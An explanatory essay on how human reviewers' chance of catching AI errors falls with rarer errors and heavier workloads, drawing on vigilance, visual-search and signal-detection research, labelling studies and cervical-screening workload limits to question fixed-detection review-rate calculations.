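# How reviewer error detection changes with workload and AI accuracy, and what that does to the optimal rate of human review

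## The review-rate calculation with a fixed chance of catching errors

In human review, a person checks an AI system's output, such as a benefit calculation or a figure read off an invoice, and corrects any errors before anyone acts on it. Organisations do this to protect themselves and their customers, and sometimes because the law requires it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems by people who can detect and address anomalies. But reviewers cost money, so organisations have to choose a review rate, r, which is the share of outputs they send to reviewers.

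Analysts usually set the review rate with a short cost calculation that needs four numbers. One is the chance that a reviewer who looks at a wrong output will notice the error. Analysts normally treat this chance as constant, but psychologists have had reason since the 1940s to doubt that it is.

### The rule and an example

Suppose that a share q of the outputs is wrong before review. This is the error rate. A wrong output that gets through costs L, examining one output costs c, and a reviewer who examines a wrong output catches the error with probability D, the detection probability. Without review, the expected loss on each output is qL. With review it is q(1 − D)L, since only the missed errors remain, plus the cost of the review. The difference between the two is the review value of one output:

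review value = qDL − c

Review therefore pays when qDL > c.

Suppose an AI system gets 1% of its outputs wrong, and each uncaught error costs $2,000. A review costs $4 and catches 80% of errors. Each review then saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $16 in expected losses, or $12 after paying the reviewer. If reviewers check 10,000 outputs, they catch 80 of the 100 errors, and the escape rate (the share of all outputs that are wrong and get through) falls from 1% to 0.2%.

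If reviewers examine a share r of N outputs, all alike, the total value of review is rN(qDL − c). Each review adds the same amount, qDL − c, so the best policy is to review everything when that amount is positive and nothing when it is negative. A rate in between makes sense only when the outputs differ. An organisation that can estimate a separate error probability for each output should then review those above the break-even error rate, q† = c/(DL). In the example this is 4/(0.8 × 2,000), or 0.25%.

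At an error rate of 1%, review breaks even if reviewers catch only 20% of errors, so a poor estimate of D is unlikely to change the decision to review. At an error rate of 0.3%, reviewers must catch 67% of errors for review to break even. The decision is therefore most sensitive to D when errors are rare, as they become when an AI system improves.

Recent papers use several versions of the rule. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) studies how to combine two reports on whether an answer is faulty. Under its rule, an answer goes to a person whenever the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review as a share of the loss that review prevents. This is equivalent to setting D to 1. When the probability of a fault is 30%, review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss, but not if it costs 40%.

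*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for imperfect reviewers, but it holds fixed the probability that a field is still wrong after review, rather than the probability of catching an error. With the 0.2% escape rate from the example, this change in assumption alone, without any new data on reviewers, raises the break-even error rate from 0.25% to 0.4%. Keeping that probability fixed implies that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Leaving 0.2% of fields wrong means catching 80% of errors when 1% of fields are wrong, but only half of them when 0.4% are.

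### Food-benefit payments: a current calculation

A simulation from November 2026 shows how much the result can depend on these constants. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Under a 2025 law, states that get 6% or more of their benefit dollars wrong must pay part of the cost of the benefits, starting in October 2027. Many states are therefore interested in having experienced staff check cases before payment. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, compared three ways of directing these checks, using federal quality-control records in which auditors had already identified the errors.

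In the first design, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and staff search chosen parts of each case, such as earned income, starting with the riskiest cases. In the second, an AI system flags specific discrepancies for staff to check. In the third, which combines the two, staff check the flags first, in order of case risk, and then search the cases without flags. Chohlas-Wood simulated the AI flags from the recorded errors, giving each error that an AI could plausibly see an 80% chance of a flag and adding enough false flags that 80% of all flags marked real errors.

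Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined design brought 26 below 6%, risk ranking alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where both the combined design and risk ranking alone got below 6%, risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much.

Reviewers in this simulation have a fixed chance of catching errors for each type of review. A reviewer who checks a real flag corrects the error 80% of the time, and each check takes five minutes. A reviewer who searches one unflagged part of a case corrects an error there 50% of the time, and each search takes ten minutes. In an hour, a reviewer paid $40 checks 12 flags and corrects about 7.7 errors, at a cost of about $5.20 per correction. If one in twenty unflagged parts contains an error (an illustrative figure), a reviewer searching them corrects one error about every seven hours, at a cost of roughly $267.

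Chohlas-Wood also tested other values. The combined design reached the target in 24 of the 27 jurisdictions with 60% success on flagged errors, and in all 27 with 100%. Raising the success of ordinary searches from 50% to 80% or 90% cut the cost ratio from about seven to 2.8 or 2.5, respectively. The combined design stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions throughout, so the paper's main comparison holds up fairly well, but the size of the cost advantage clearly depends on the assumed success rates.

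Each of these tests uses a different value of D, but D is still constant within each test. The 50% applies both at the top of the risk ranking, where errors are common, and at the bottom, where a reviewer may go through many cases and find nothing. It also stays the same however many cases the state gives each reviewer. The tests only raise the figure for ordinary searches, but if people search less well when there is little to find, the figure to test is below 50%. Chohlas-Wood describes the detection and correction figures as assumptions that seem plausible, and calls for pilots to measure how reviewers perform.

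### Mackworth's clock and Bainbridge's ironies

Doubt that people detect targets at a constant rate goes back to the Second World War. British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why in 1943.

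Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes Mackworth's clock test, which was designed to be dull. People watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white face, one step every second, and had to report whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred steps, which matches the error rate in the example above. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest in between.

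Accuracy dropped by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session, according to the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. A half-hour rest restored performance completely. A telephone message urging the watcher to try harder sharply improved performance, while a warning to expect more signals at a certain time had no effect.

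Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes, and similar limits are still in use. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) lists breaks every 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screeners and every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening. However, the same paper studied mammograms from more than a million women and found no fall in cancer detection with time on task.

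*Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) combined the results of 37 laboratory vigilance studies and found that for stationary signals the loss in detection was small and essentially complete within about 35 minutes. Moving signals, like Mackworth's pointer, gave larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. The underlying studies were weak, and none met Teichner's original standards, partly because few had established how well people could detect the signal at the start. They support a real but often modest drop in D early in a watch, from a starting level that varies a good deal between tasks.

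*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) extended the research on monitoring from radar screens to automated chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of these is to monitor the automatic system and notice when it goes wrong. Citing Mackworth's work, Bainbridge wrote that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not monitor equipment well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does little to fix this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

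The second part of the argument does not depend on boredom. If the computer is used because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions one by one and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. A reviewer in that position would miss errors even when fresh and attentive.

Bainbridge reported no new experiment, and the paper's claim that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" is much stronger than a claim that accuracy drops by 10%. Incident records lend the general point some support. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, cite an analysis of a NASA database of aviation incidents in which 77% of the cases with suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. But something had already gone wrong in those cases,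 so they can't be used to calculate the rate at which monitors miss faults, which the review calculation needs.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reviewer can miss more errors for two different reasons, which signal detection theory can separate. Psychologists began applying the theory to vigilance in the early 1960s. When an output is wrong, the reviewer either flags it (a hit) or passes it (a miss). When an output is right, flagging it is a false alarm. D is the hit rate.

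The theory assumes that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but the two ranges overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The reviewer flags any output that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion, called the criterion.

In this example, 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve within each group, with an average of 0 for correct outputs and d′ for wrong ones.

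| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, criterion at 1.16 | 8 | 2 | 122 |
| d′ = 2, criterion raised to 2 | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| d′ reduced to 1.16, criterion at 1.16 | 5 | 5 | 122 |

The first reviewer has the D of 0.8 used earlier, while D has fallen to 0.5 for the other two. The second reviewer can tell correct output from errors as well as before but has become reluctant to object, so both hits and false alarms have dropped. The third has become worse at telling them apart and raises as many false alarms as before. A manager might reverse the second reviewer's loss by changing instructions or incentives. The third reviewer needs more time, better information or an easier task.

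The fixed-D rule has no term for the false alarms shown in the table. If each false alarm took $10 of time to resolve, the first reviewer's false alarms would add an average of about $1.22 to the cost of a review.

Researchers have disagreed from the start about which of the two changes explains the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) describes two 1963 papers that reached opposite answers. Broadbent and Gregory found a more cautious criterion, while Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of discrimination. The National Academies chapter attributes the decrement mostly to the change in criterion, and limits true losses of discrimination to very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast pace. A third possible explanation is that people stop looking for a while. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report that caution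 and lapses of attention reliably predicted the decrement in more recent studies, but discrimination did not.

### Two ways in which detection could change

Unlike time on watch, the error rate and the amount of work are terms in the review calculation, and vigilance experiments have varied both. The National Academies chapter reports that detection improves when signals are more frequent and worsens when the events people must inspect come faster. The second effect persists even when the share of events that are signals stays the same, so rarer signals can't fully explain it. If either effect carries over to people who check AI output, their detection rate is endogenous, meaning it depends on the error rate, the workload or the review policy.

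In the first case, D depends on the error rate q. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people looked at a row of six discs every two seconds and reported any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of such rows ranged from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms both rose with that share, as they would if people became more willing to report a target when targets were common. If reviewers of AI output behaved the same way, a better AI system would lower the value of checking for two reasons: there would be fewer errors to catch, and reviewers would be more likely to miss each one. The break-even formula c/(DL) would then no longer give the threshold directly, because D would itself depend on the error rate.

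Alternatively, D may depend on load, w, the number of items each reviewer must examine in a given period. With N outputs and R reviewers, w = rN/R, so a higher review rate means a heavier load unless the organisation hires more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) models oversight this way, with the chance of detection falling once the work exceeds the reviewers' capacity, because some outputs go unchecked or each gets a less thorough check. Naito presents the capacity limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis. But if it holds even roughly, each additional review reduces the attention available for the others, an effect the standard calculation omits. The all-or-nothing result relied on every review being worth the same, so the best review rate may now lie between reviewing nothing and reviewing everything.

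An organisation may have trouble seeing either change in its own records. It observes the errors its reviewers catch, a fraction qD of the outputs, and Naito points out that its feedback responds only to those. Eight catches per 1,000 outputs could come from an error rate of 1% and a D of 0.8, with two errors missed, or from an error rate of 1.6% and a D of 0.5, with eight missed.

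## Rare targets in visual search

Baddeley and Colquhoun's participants, who watched for an oversized disc, always knew where to look. People who review an AI system's work usually don't, so they have to search for errors as well as recognise them. Psychologists study both steps in visual search experiments, where people look through a display of objects for a target that may be absent. The share of displays that contain a target, or prevalence, corresponds to the error rate q, and the share of targets that people find corresponds to D. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

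### Misses at high and low prevalence

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported the effect in 2005, using displays somewhat like the X-ray images that airport baggage screeners see. They told people after each answer whether it was right. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

With a gap of that size, an organisation could overestimate D if errors are much more common in its test set than in its real work. If half the outputs in the test set are wrong, reviewers might catch 93% of the errors. The organisation would then expect reviewers to miss 7 of the 100 errors in 10,000 real outputs with a 1% error rate, but they could miss 30.

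Some of these misses come from haste. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked 20 young adults to find a tool among pictures of toys, clothing, birds, fruit and vegetables. The ten who could not change an answer missed 10% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%. The other ten could reverse their last answer by pressing a key during the next display, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10% at the same three rates. Before corrections, the second group had missed about as many tools as the first, so they had often noticed the tool but pressed "absent" anyway.

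Rarity may still increase misses when people can correct themselves. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that it does not, but their groups of ten were too small to establish that, and the miss rate rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare. In 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that people still frequently missed some types of rare target when they could make corrections.

Detection can fall much further when a particular kind of target is very rare. In a game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found that detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency. If reviewers of AI output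 behave like these players, they may be good at catching the system's common mistakes but poor at catching its rare ones, and a single average D would not show the difference.

The largest summary of this research, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a search task at medium prevalence (40% to 60%) and the same task at low prevalence (1% to 30%, but mostly 2% to 5%). The differences are in Hedges' g, which is the medium-prevalence figure minus the low-prevalence one, expressed in standard deviations. When targets were rare, searchers could tell them from other objects about as well (g = 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37), but their criterion was far stricter, meaning they were more reluctant to report a target (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to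 −1.46).

The direction of this shift is more certain than its size. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects because the papers did not report enough data. They think real differences between tasks more likely explain why smaller studies reported larger shifts, and they expect a new study's result to fall between −3.50 and −0.10, entirely on one side of zero. But they calculated that range from the same published studies, so publication bias could have affected it too. The true average shift may well be smaller than 1.80.

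The shift was also larger, by about 0.97, in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that no target was present. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.08 to 1.86, but Caruso and colleagues reasonably warn that laboratory experiments may overstate the effect for workplaces where people get little immediate feedback. Many reviewers of AI output work in such places.

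### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* that rarity affects two decisions. The searcher uses a criterion to decide whether each object looks enough like a target to report, and a quitting threshold to decide when to give up and answer that nothing is there. In their experiment, the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" both changed with prevalence, while d′ and the time people took to report a target did not.

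A searcher with a strict criterion may look at a target and dismiss it, while one with a low quitting threshold may stop searching before looking at it. Eye-tracking studies support the second mechanism. People look at fewer objects in each display as target prevalence falls, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

An incomplete search and a higher criterion for reporting a target can be hard to tell apart in a reviewer's record, because both reduce hits and false alarms. Someone who examines only half of a display is less likely both to find the target and to mistake something else for it.

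*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that slowing people down has done little to help in the experiments that tried it, so early stopping may not be the whole explanation. One possible reason, suggested by Fleck and Mitroff, is that people who face a penalty for answering too fast wait before they start searching. A minimum time on the review screen could fail in the same way.

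Without feedback, people also have to guess how long a search should take. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, proposed that people base this guess on how long they took to find earlier targets. To test this, the researchers used an eye tracker to make a target appear near where a person was looking, at a time they chose. The average time to find a target affected when people gave up on displays without one, but the variability of that time did not. A reviewer who has mostly caught obvious errors may therefore stop too early to catch subtle ones.

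### What an ideal reviewer would do

A stricter criterion can be reasonable when almost every output is right, because even a slightly suspicious output is probably right and objecting to it wastes time. We can use signal detection theory to calculate how often a reviewer would catch errors if they chose the criterion that minimises the expected loss from misses and false alarms. Psychologists call such a reviewer an ideal observer.

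Let x be the suspicion that an output arouses, which follows the same two bell curves as before, centred on 0 for correct outputs and on d′ for wrong ones. The reviewer should flag an output when the chance that it is wrong, times the cost of a miss, exceeds the chance that it is right, times the cost of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as flagging it when a wrong output is more than β times as likely as a correct one to arouse that much suspicion, where

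β = ((1 − q)/q) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For these two bell curves, the ratio of the likelihoods is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the best criterion, d′/2 + ln β/d′. The reviewer catches the wrong outputs that lie above it, so

D = Φ(d′/2 − ln β/d′)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − ln β/d′).

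The table gives the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5.

| Error rate | D, equal costs | False alarms, equal costs | D, misses 20 times as costly | False alarms, misses 20 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 10.6% | 0.99 | 47.9% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.7% | 0.94 | 17.6% |
| 1% | 0.28 | 0.1% | 0.73 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.07 | under 0.01% | 0.38 | 0.2% |

This reviewer never gets tired or bored, and is equally good at telling right from wrong in every row. Yet D falls from 0.89 to 0.28 as the error rate drops from 50% to 1%, only because flagging doubtful outputs stops being worthwhile. Weighting misses 20 times as heavily raises D to 0.73, but it falls again if errors become ten times rarer.

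Real searchers seem to adjust less than an ideal observer would. The hits and false alarms of Fleck and Mitroff's first group imply a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence. An ideal observer with that d′ who missed 10% of the tools at 50% prevalence would miss about 40% at 2% prevalence, if misses and false alarms stayed as serious as before. The participants missed 31%. The comparison is rough because it uses group averages and there were very few false alarms. But *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards* describes the same tendency in a task where the target could appear in either of two places. People favoured the more likely or better-paid place too little to maximise their earnings.

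Much of the low-prevalence effect therefore looks like a sensible, if incomplete, response to rarity. The hasty answers are harder to defend, because Fleck and Mitroff's second group corrected many of their misses as soon as they could. They would have had no reason to do so if they had been weighing the evidence correctly.

An ideal reviewer may still serve the organisation badly, because the costs in β are those the reviewer faces. In the earlier example, the error rate was 1%, and each error cost $2,000 and each false alarm $10. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 who weighed mistakes by those costs would catch 94% of errors, and each review would be worth about $13 after paying for false alarms. If the same reviewer were blamed equally for false alarms and misses, perhaps because colleagues complain about delays, they would catch 28% of errors, and each review would be worth about $1.60.

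If detection of rare targets falls because of how reviewers weigh misses against false alarms, changing that weighting should raise it again. Kunar and colleagues cite experiments in which paying people for correct answers and penalising misses, or paying more for rare targets, reduced the low-prevalence effect. Their own first experiment used feedback instead of payments. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. The researchers told one group that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%, regardless of how they had actually performed. This group missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a group given no feedback, with no significant change in d′. Telling another group that it was doing better than average made no difference.

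This kind of pressure can raise false alarms without reducing misses, as happened when Kunar and colleagues gave people false feedback about both kinds of error. Rewards have limits too. Bohil and Maddox, in *On the generality of optimal versus objective classifier feedback effects*, report that people told to maximise their reward still put too much weight on accuracy. When errors are rare and serious, a reviewer who does this will pass too many of them.

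### Labelling rare blood cells

Organisations often try to make up for missed errors by asking several people and taking the majority view. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied how well this works when people label images to train AI systems. They first reanalysed two experiments in which students judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous cells. The students got no feedback in the main part of these experiments, but they knew what share of the cells in each block were blasts. The students missed more blasts when blasts were rarer, so knowing the rate seems to be enough to produce the effect.

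When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. This is because if three people each independently catch an error with probability D, at least two of them catch it with probability D³ + 3D²(1 − D), which is less than D whenever D is below one half. At the other prevalence levels, where most students caught most blasts, majority voting reduced misses.

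Flagging an output whenever at least one of three reviewers objects could avoid this problem. Reviewers who each caught 49% of errors would together catch 87%, though they would also raise more false alarms. The 87% figure holds only if they miss errors independently, which is optimistic when they share the same bias and find the same cases difficult.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and only these brought feedback and counted towards the prizes. The researchers set the share of blasts among these images at either 20% or 50%. Blasts made up 20% of the remaining, unlabelled images for everyone. The researchers also asked some people for a yes or no and others for a probability.

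When 20% of the known images were blasts, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When 50% of the known images were blasts, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, even though the unlabelled images were the same. The increase changed people's impression of how common blasts were, but it also raised the share of blasts among all the images they saw from 20% to 30%.

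Pooling helped in the field experiment, but when 20% of the known images showed blasts, the pooled yes-or-no answers of nine people still missed 28% of blasts. AI models trained on those labels missed 24%. Averaging nine people's probability estimates produced fewer misses than pooling yes-or-no answers, because an estimate of 45% carries more information than a "no".

The researchers got the best results by correcting the probabilities. They multiplied the log-odds of each answer by one number and added another, choosing both numbers to fit the images with known answers. Correcting each person's answers separately raised misses to about 58% and lowered false alarms to about 3%. Averaging nine people's corrected answers, then correcting the average in the same way, lowered misses to about 9% and kept false alarms at about 3%.

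Epping and colleagues say that correcting each person's answers separately can go too far. The ideal-observer formula suggests that a 58% miss rate may have been about right for one person. The uncorrected answers imply a d′ of about 1.5, and the researchers counted any probability above 50% as a "yes", which treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. If 20% of cells are blasts and the errors are weighted this way, an ideal observer with that d′ would miss about 58% of blasts and raise false alarms on about 5% of other cells. The final error rates imply a d′ of about 3.2, so combining nine people's judgments roughly doubled discrimination. But the averaged probabilities were too low, and without the second correction most blasts would have stayed below the 50% cut-off.

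### From visible targets to errors in AI output

The formula for D assumes only that wrong outputs tend to look more suspicious than right ones and that reviewers weigh the consequences of their mistakes, so it isn't limited to images. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly describes monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task that depends on the cues available to people and on the consequences they expect from errors and interventions. The stricter criterion should therefore carry over, at least in part, to people who check text, code or decisions. Expertise probably gives little protection. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports that mammographers missed more cancers in ordinary clinical work than when half the cases were cancers.

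Hasty key presses may be a problem in fewer kinds of review. Fleck and Mitroff's participants searched 1,400 displays at under three seconds each, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. A reviewer who clicks "approve" every few seconds works more like those participants, and might benefit from a button to undo the last answer. Someone who spends an hour on a contract is unlikely to approve it by reflex.

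For some kinds of error, the criterion may shift the other way, so that reviewers flag more borderline cases as errors become rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Levari and others in which people sorted items that varied by degree. When one category became rarer and people got no feedback, they began to include more borderline items in it. In visual search, withholding feedback has weakened or removed the low-prevalence effect without reliably reversing it. But a reviewer deciding whether a summary is misleading is also judging a matter of degree, and may start to object to smaller faults as serious ones become rarer.

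The biggest difference is probably how hard it is to tell a target from a non-target. Kunar and colleagues chose cancers that an untrained person could clearly see once they looked at the right spot. A wrong figure in a report looks like a right one, and the reviewer may have to find the original source to tell them apart. This lowers d′, which makes D more sensitive to the error rate because the formula divides ln β by d′. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% lowers D from 0.94 to 0.73 when d′ is 2.5, but from 0.90 to 0.38 when d′ is 1.5.

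*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that discrimination, the ability to tell defective code from correct code, is a problem when people check code. In the experiment, 36 people completed Python tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code with a defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while feeling confident that the code was fine. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some saw such evidence and misread it. Making participants more willing to object would help little if they could not tell which code was defective.

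Expectations also seem to matter. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking the AI's work at first, then stopping once it was clearly doing a good job. Several didn't realise that they hadn't been checking properly until an output was plainly wrong, and one of them became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. These accounts fit the idea that people check harder when they expect errors, but we can't tell from a few people's recollections how quickly D falls as an AI system makes fewer mistakes.

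## Less time per item: cervical slides and patent applications

Reviewers can also miss errors because they have too little time for each item, even when errors are common. Laboratory screeners look for abnormal cells on slides from cervical (Pap) tests, and patent examiners look for reasons to refuse patent applications. Researchers have compared both groups' decisions before and after they had to work faster.

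### From 100 slides a day to 200

A slide from a Pap test holds thousands of cells, and the screener has to find the few that might develop into cancer. Pathologists normally see only the slides that screeners flag, so usually no one re-examines a slide that a screener passes.

Rules under a 1988 US law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, limit a screener who searches whole slides by eye to 100 slides in a working day of at least eight hours. At that limit, an eight-hour day allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) reports that the 100-slide limit is based on expert consensus. Laboratories must also set an individual limit for each screener.

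In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, in which a computer scans each slide and selects 22 small areas (fields of view) for the screener to inspect. The screener can pass the slide if they all look normal, and searches the whole slide if any looks abnormal. Since most slides need only the shorter check, the FDA set the daily limit at 200 slides, of which no more than 100 could have a full review.

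*Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012) explains how the FDA's figure of 200 slides a day was extrapolated from the approval trial. Researchers recorded how many slides each screener examined each day and how many hours that took. They excluded days of under four hours, calculated slides per hour, chose a rate near the top of the range and multiplied it by eight hours, with no allowance for breaks.

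Elsheikh, a pathologist who chaired a professional task force on screeners' workloads, reports how many hours the screeners worked to reach these rates. Six of the eight averaged only 4.2 to 6.1 hours of screening a day. The fastest screener's average of 230 slides a day was extrapolated from 4.2 hours of work, which comes to about 120 slides actually screened. Screeners at the laboratory that came closest to a full day averaged 109 slides in 7.8 hours. FocalPoint, a similar system that the FDA approved in 2008, has a limit of 170 slides based on a trial in which no screener averaged more than five hours a day.

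The researchers also deleted data from screeners whose accuracy fell. The limit is therefore based on the speeds of screeners whose accuracy had not visibly suffered, which comes close to assuming a constant D. Faison defends the extrapolation as a way to set an upper limit and warns against using it as a daily target. But a laboratory that wants to cut costs has a reason to use the limit as a target, and Elsheikh (2015) reports that some laboratories were encouraging screeners to meet "productivity expectations".

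The original product labels counted each slide once, even if the screener inspected the fields and then searched the whole slide. A screener with many suspicious slides could therefore do far more work than the people in the trial and still stay under the limit of 200 slides. In July 2010 the FDA changed the count so that inspecting the fields alone counts as half a slide, a full review as one, and both together as one and a half. The total may not exceed 100 in a day of at least eight hours. The trial data implied weights of about 0.3 for the fields and 1.3 for both, but the FDA raised them to make the rule simpler and safer.

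In the ThinPrep trial, 22% of slides had a full review. At that rate, a screener now reaches the limit after about 139 slides, while one who never does a full review can examine 200. The rule therefore lets screeners examine more slides if they do fewer full reviews. That makes sense if their slides are normal, but not if they have stopped noticing reasons to look further.

The FDA had little direct evidence on how long each check takes, because the approval trials did not time individual slides. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 screeners. Gutierrez reports that the median time for a full review was consistent with the limit of 100 slides a day, but that a limit based on the slower screeners' times might have to be lower. These timings do not measure what screeners miss at that speed.

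### Screeners at rising speed

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (2010), Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory to speed up over eight weeks. The screeners had 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience and used the ThinPrep system. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. In the last two weeks they tried to go about 15% faster still, although the researchers told them this was not a quota. Other staff rescreened all 9,667 slides.

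Elsheikh co-wrote a second study that repeated the design with three screeners at another laboratory, using FocalPoint. The table compares the first and last phases of both studies. The bottom row is the number of slides per day multiplied by the share the screeners called abnormal.

| | ThinPrep, usual speed | ThinPrep, fastest | FocalPoint, usual speed | FocalPoint, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
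| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Slides with a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% | 38% | 19% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| Abnormal slides found per day | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.9 | 12.0 |

The FocalPoint screeners examined 49% more slides a day but found almost no more abnormal ones. The ThinPrep screeners examined 35% more and found about 8% more abnormal slides. If the slides were similar throughout, examining more of them added few detections because it left less time for each one. Screeners may have raised some false alarms at their usual speed, so the loss of true detections could be smaller than the table suggests.

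Rescreening measures misses more directly. In the ThinPrep study, it found 11 missed abnormal slides from the first phase and 21 from the last, so the false-negative fraction rose from 3.8% to 7.0% (P = .08). But rescreeners also miss slides, and an earlier trial cited in the paper estimated that they find only 30% of the abnormal slides that others have passed. If that held here, D was about 89% at the usual speed and about 80% at the fastest.

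Elsheikh and colleagues also tripled both counts of misses to allow for weak rescreening, and reported that the difference then became highly significant (P < .01). Testing the tripled counts was a mistake, because the laboratory observed only 32 misses and multiplying them adds no evidence.

The number of abnormal findings in the last phase is also uncertain. The paper gives a total of 300 among 3,107 slides, which is 9.7%, not 8.3%, but the three screeners' separate figures add up to 267, or 8.6%. In a standard test, the fall in the abnormal rate from the first phase is still significant with 267 findings (P = .02) but not with 300 (P = .3). A total of 300 would also mean that the screeners found about 25% more abnormal slides a day, not 8% more.

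The screeners' comments afterwards make a real fall more believable. They had stopped glancing outside the 22 fields, and they ignored subtle signs that would normally lead them to search the whole slide. Two used a timer to stay on pace. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty about the work and did not think they could keep it up.

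These accounts suggest that the screeners searched less and adopted a stricter criterion. Tests for the high-risk types of human papillomavirus, which cause most cervical cancer, provide evidence for the stricter criterion. Among the slides that screeners called atypical, the mildest category of abnormality, the share that tested positive rose from 48% to 59%. That would happen if the screeners had begun to call the more doubtful slides normal. They reported low-grade lesions, which are easier to recognise, about as often as before.

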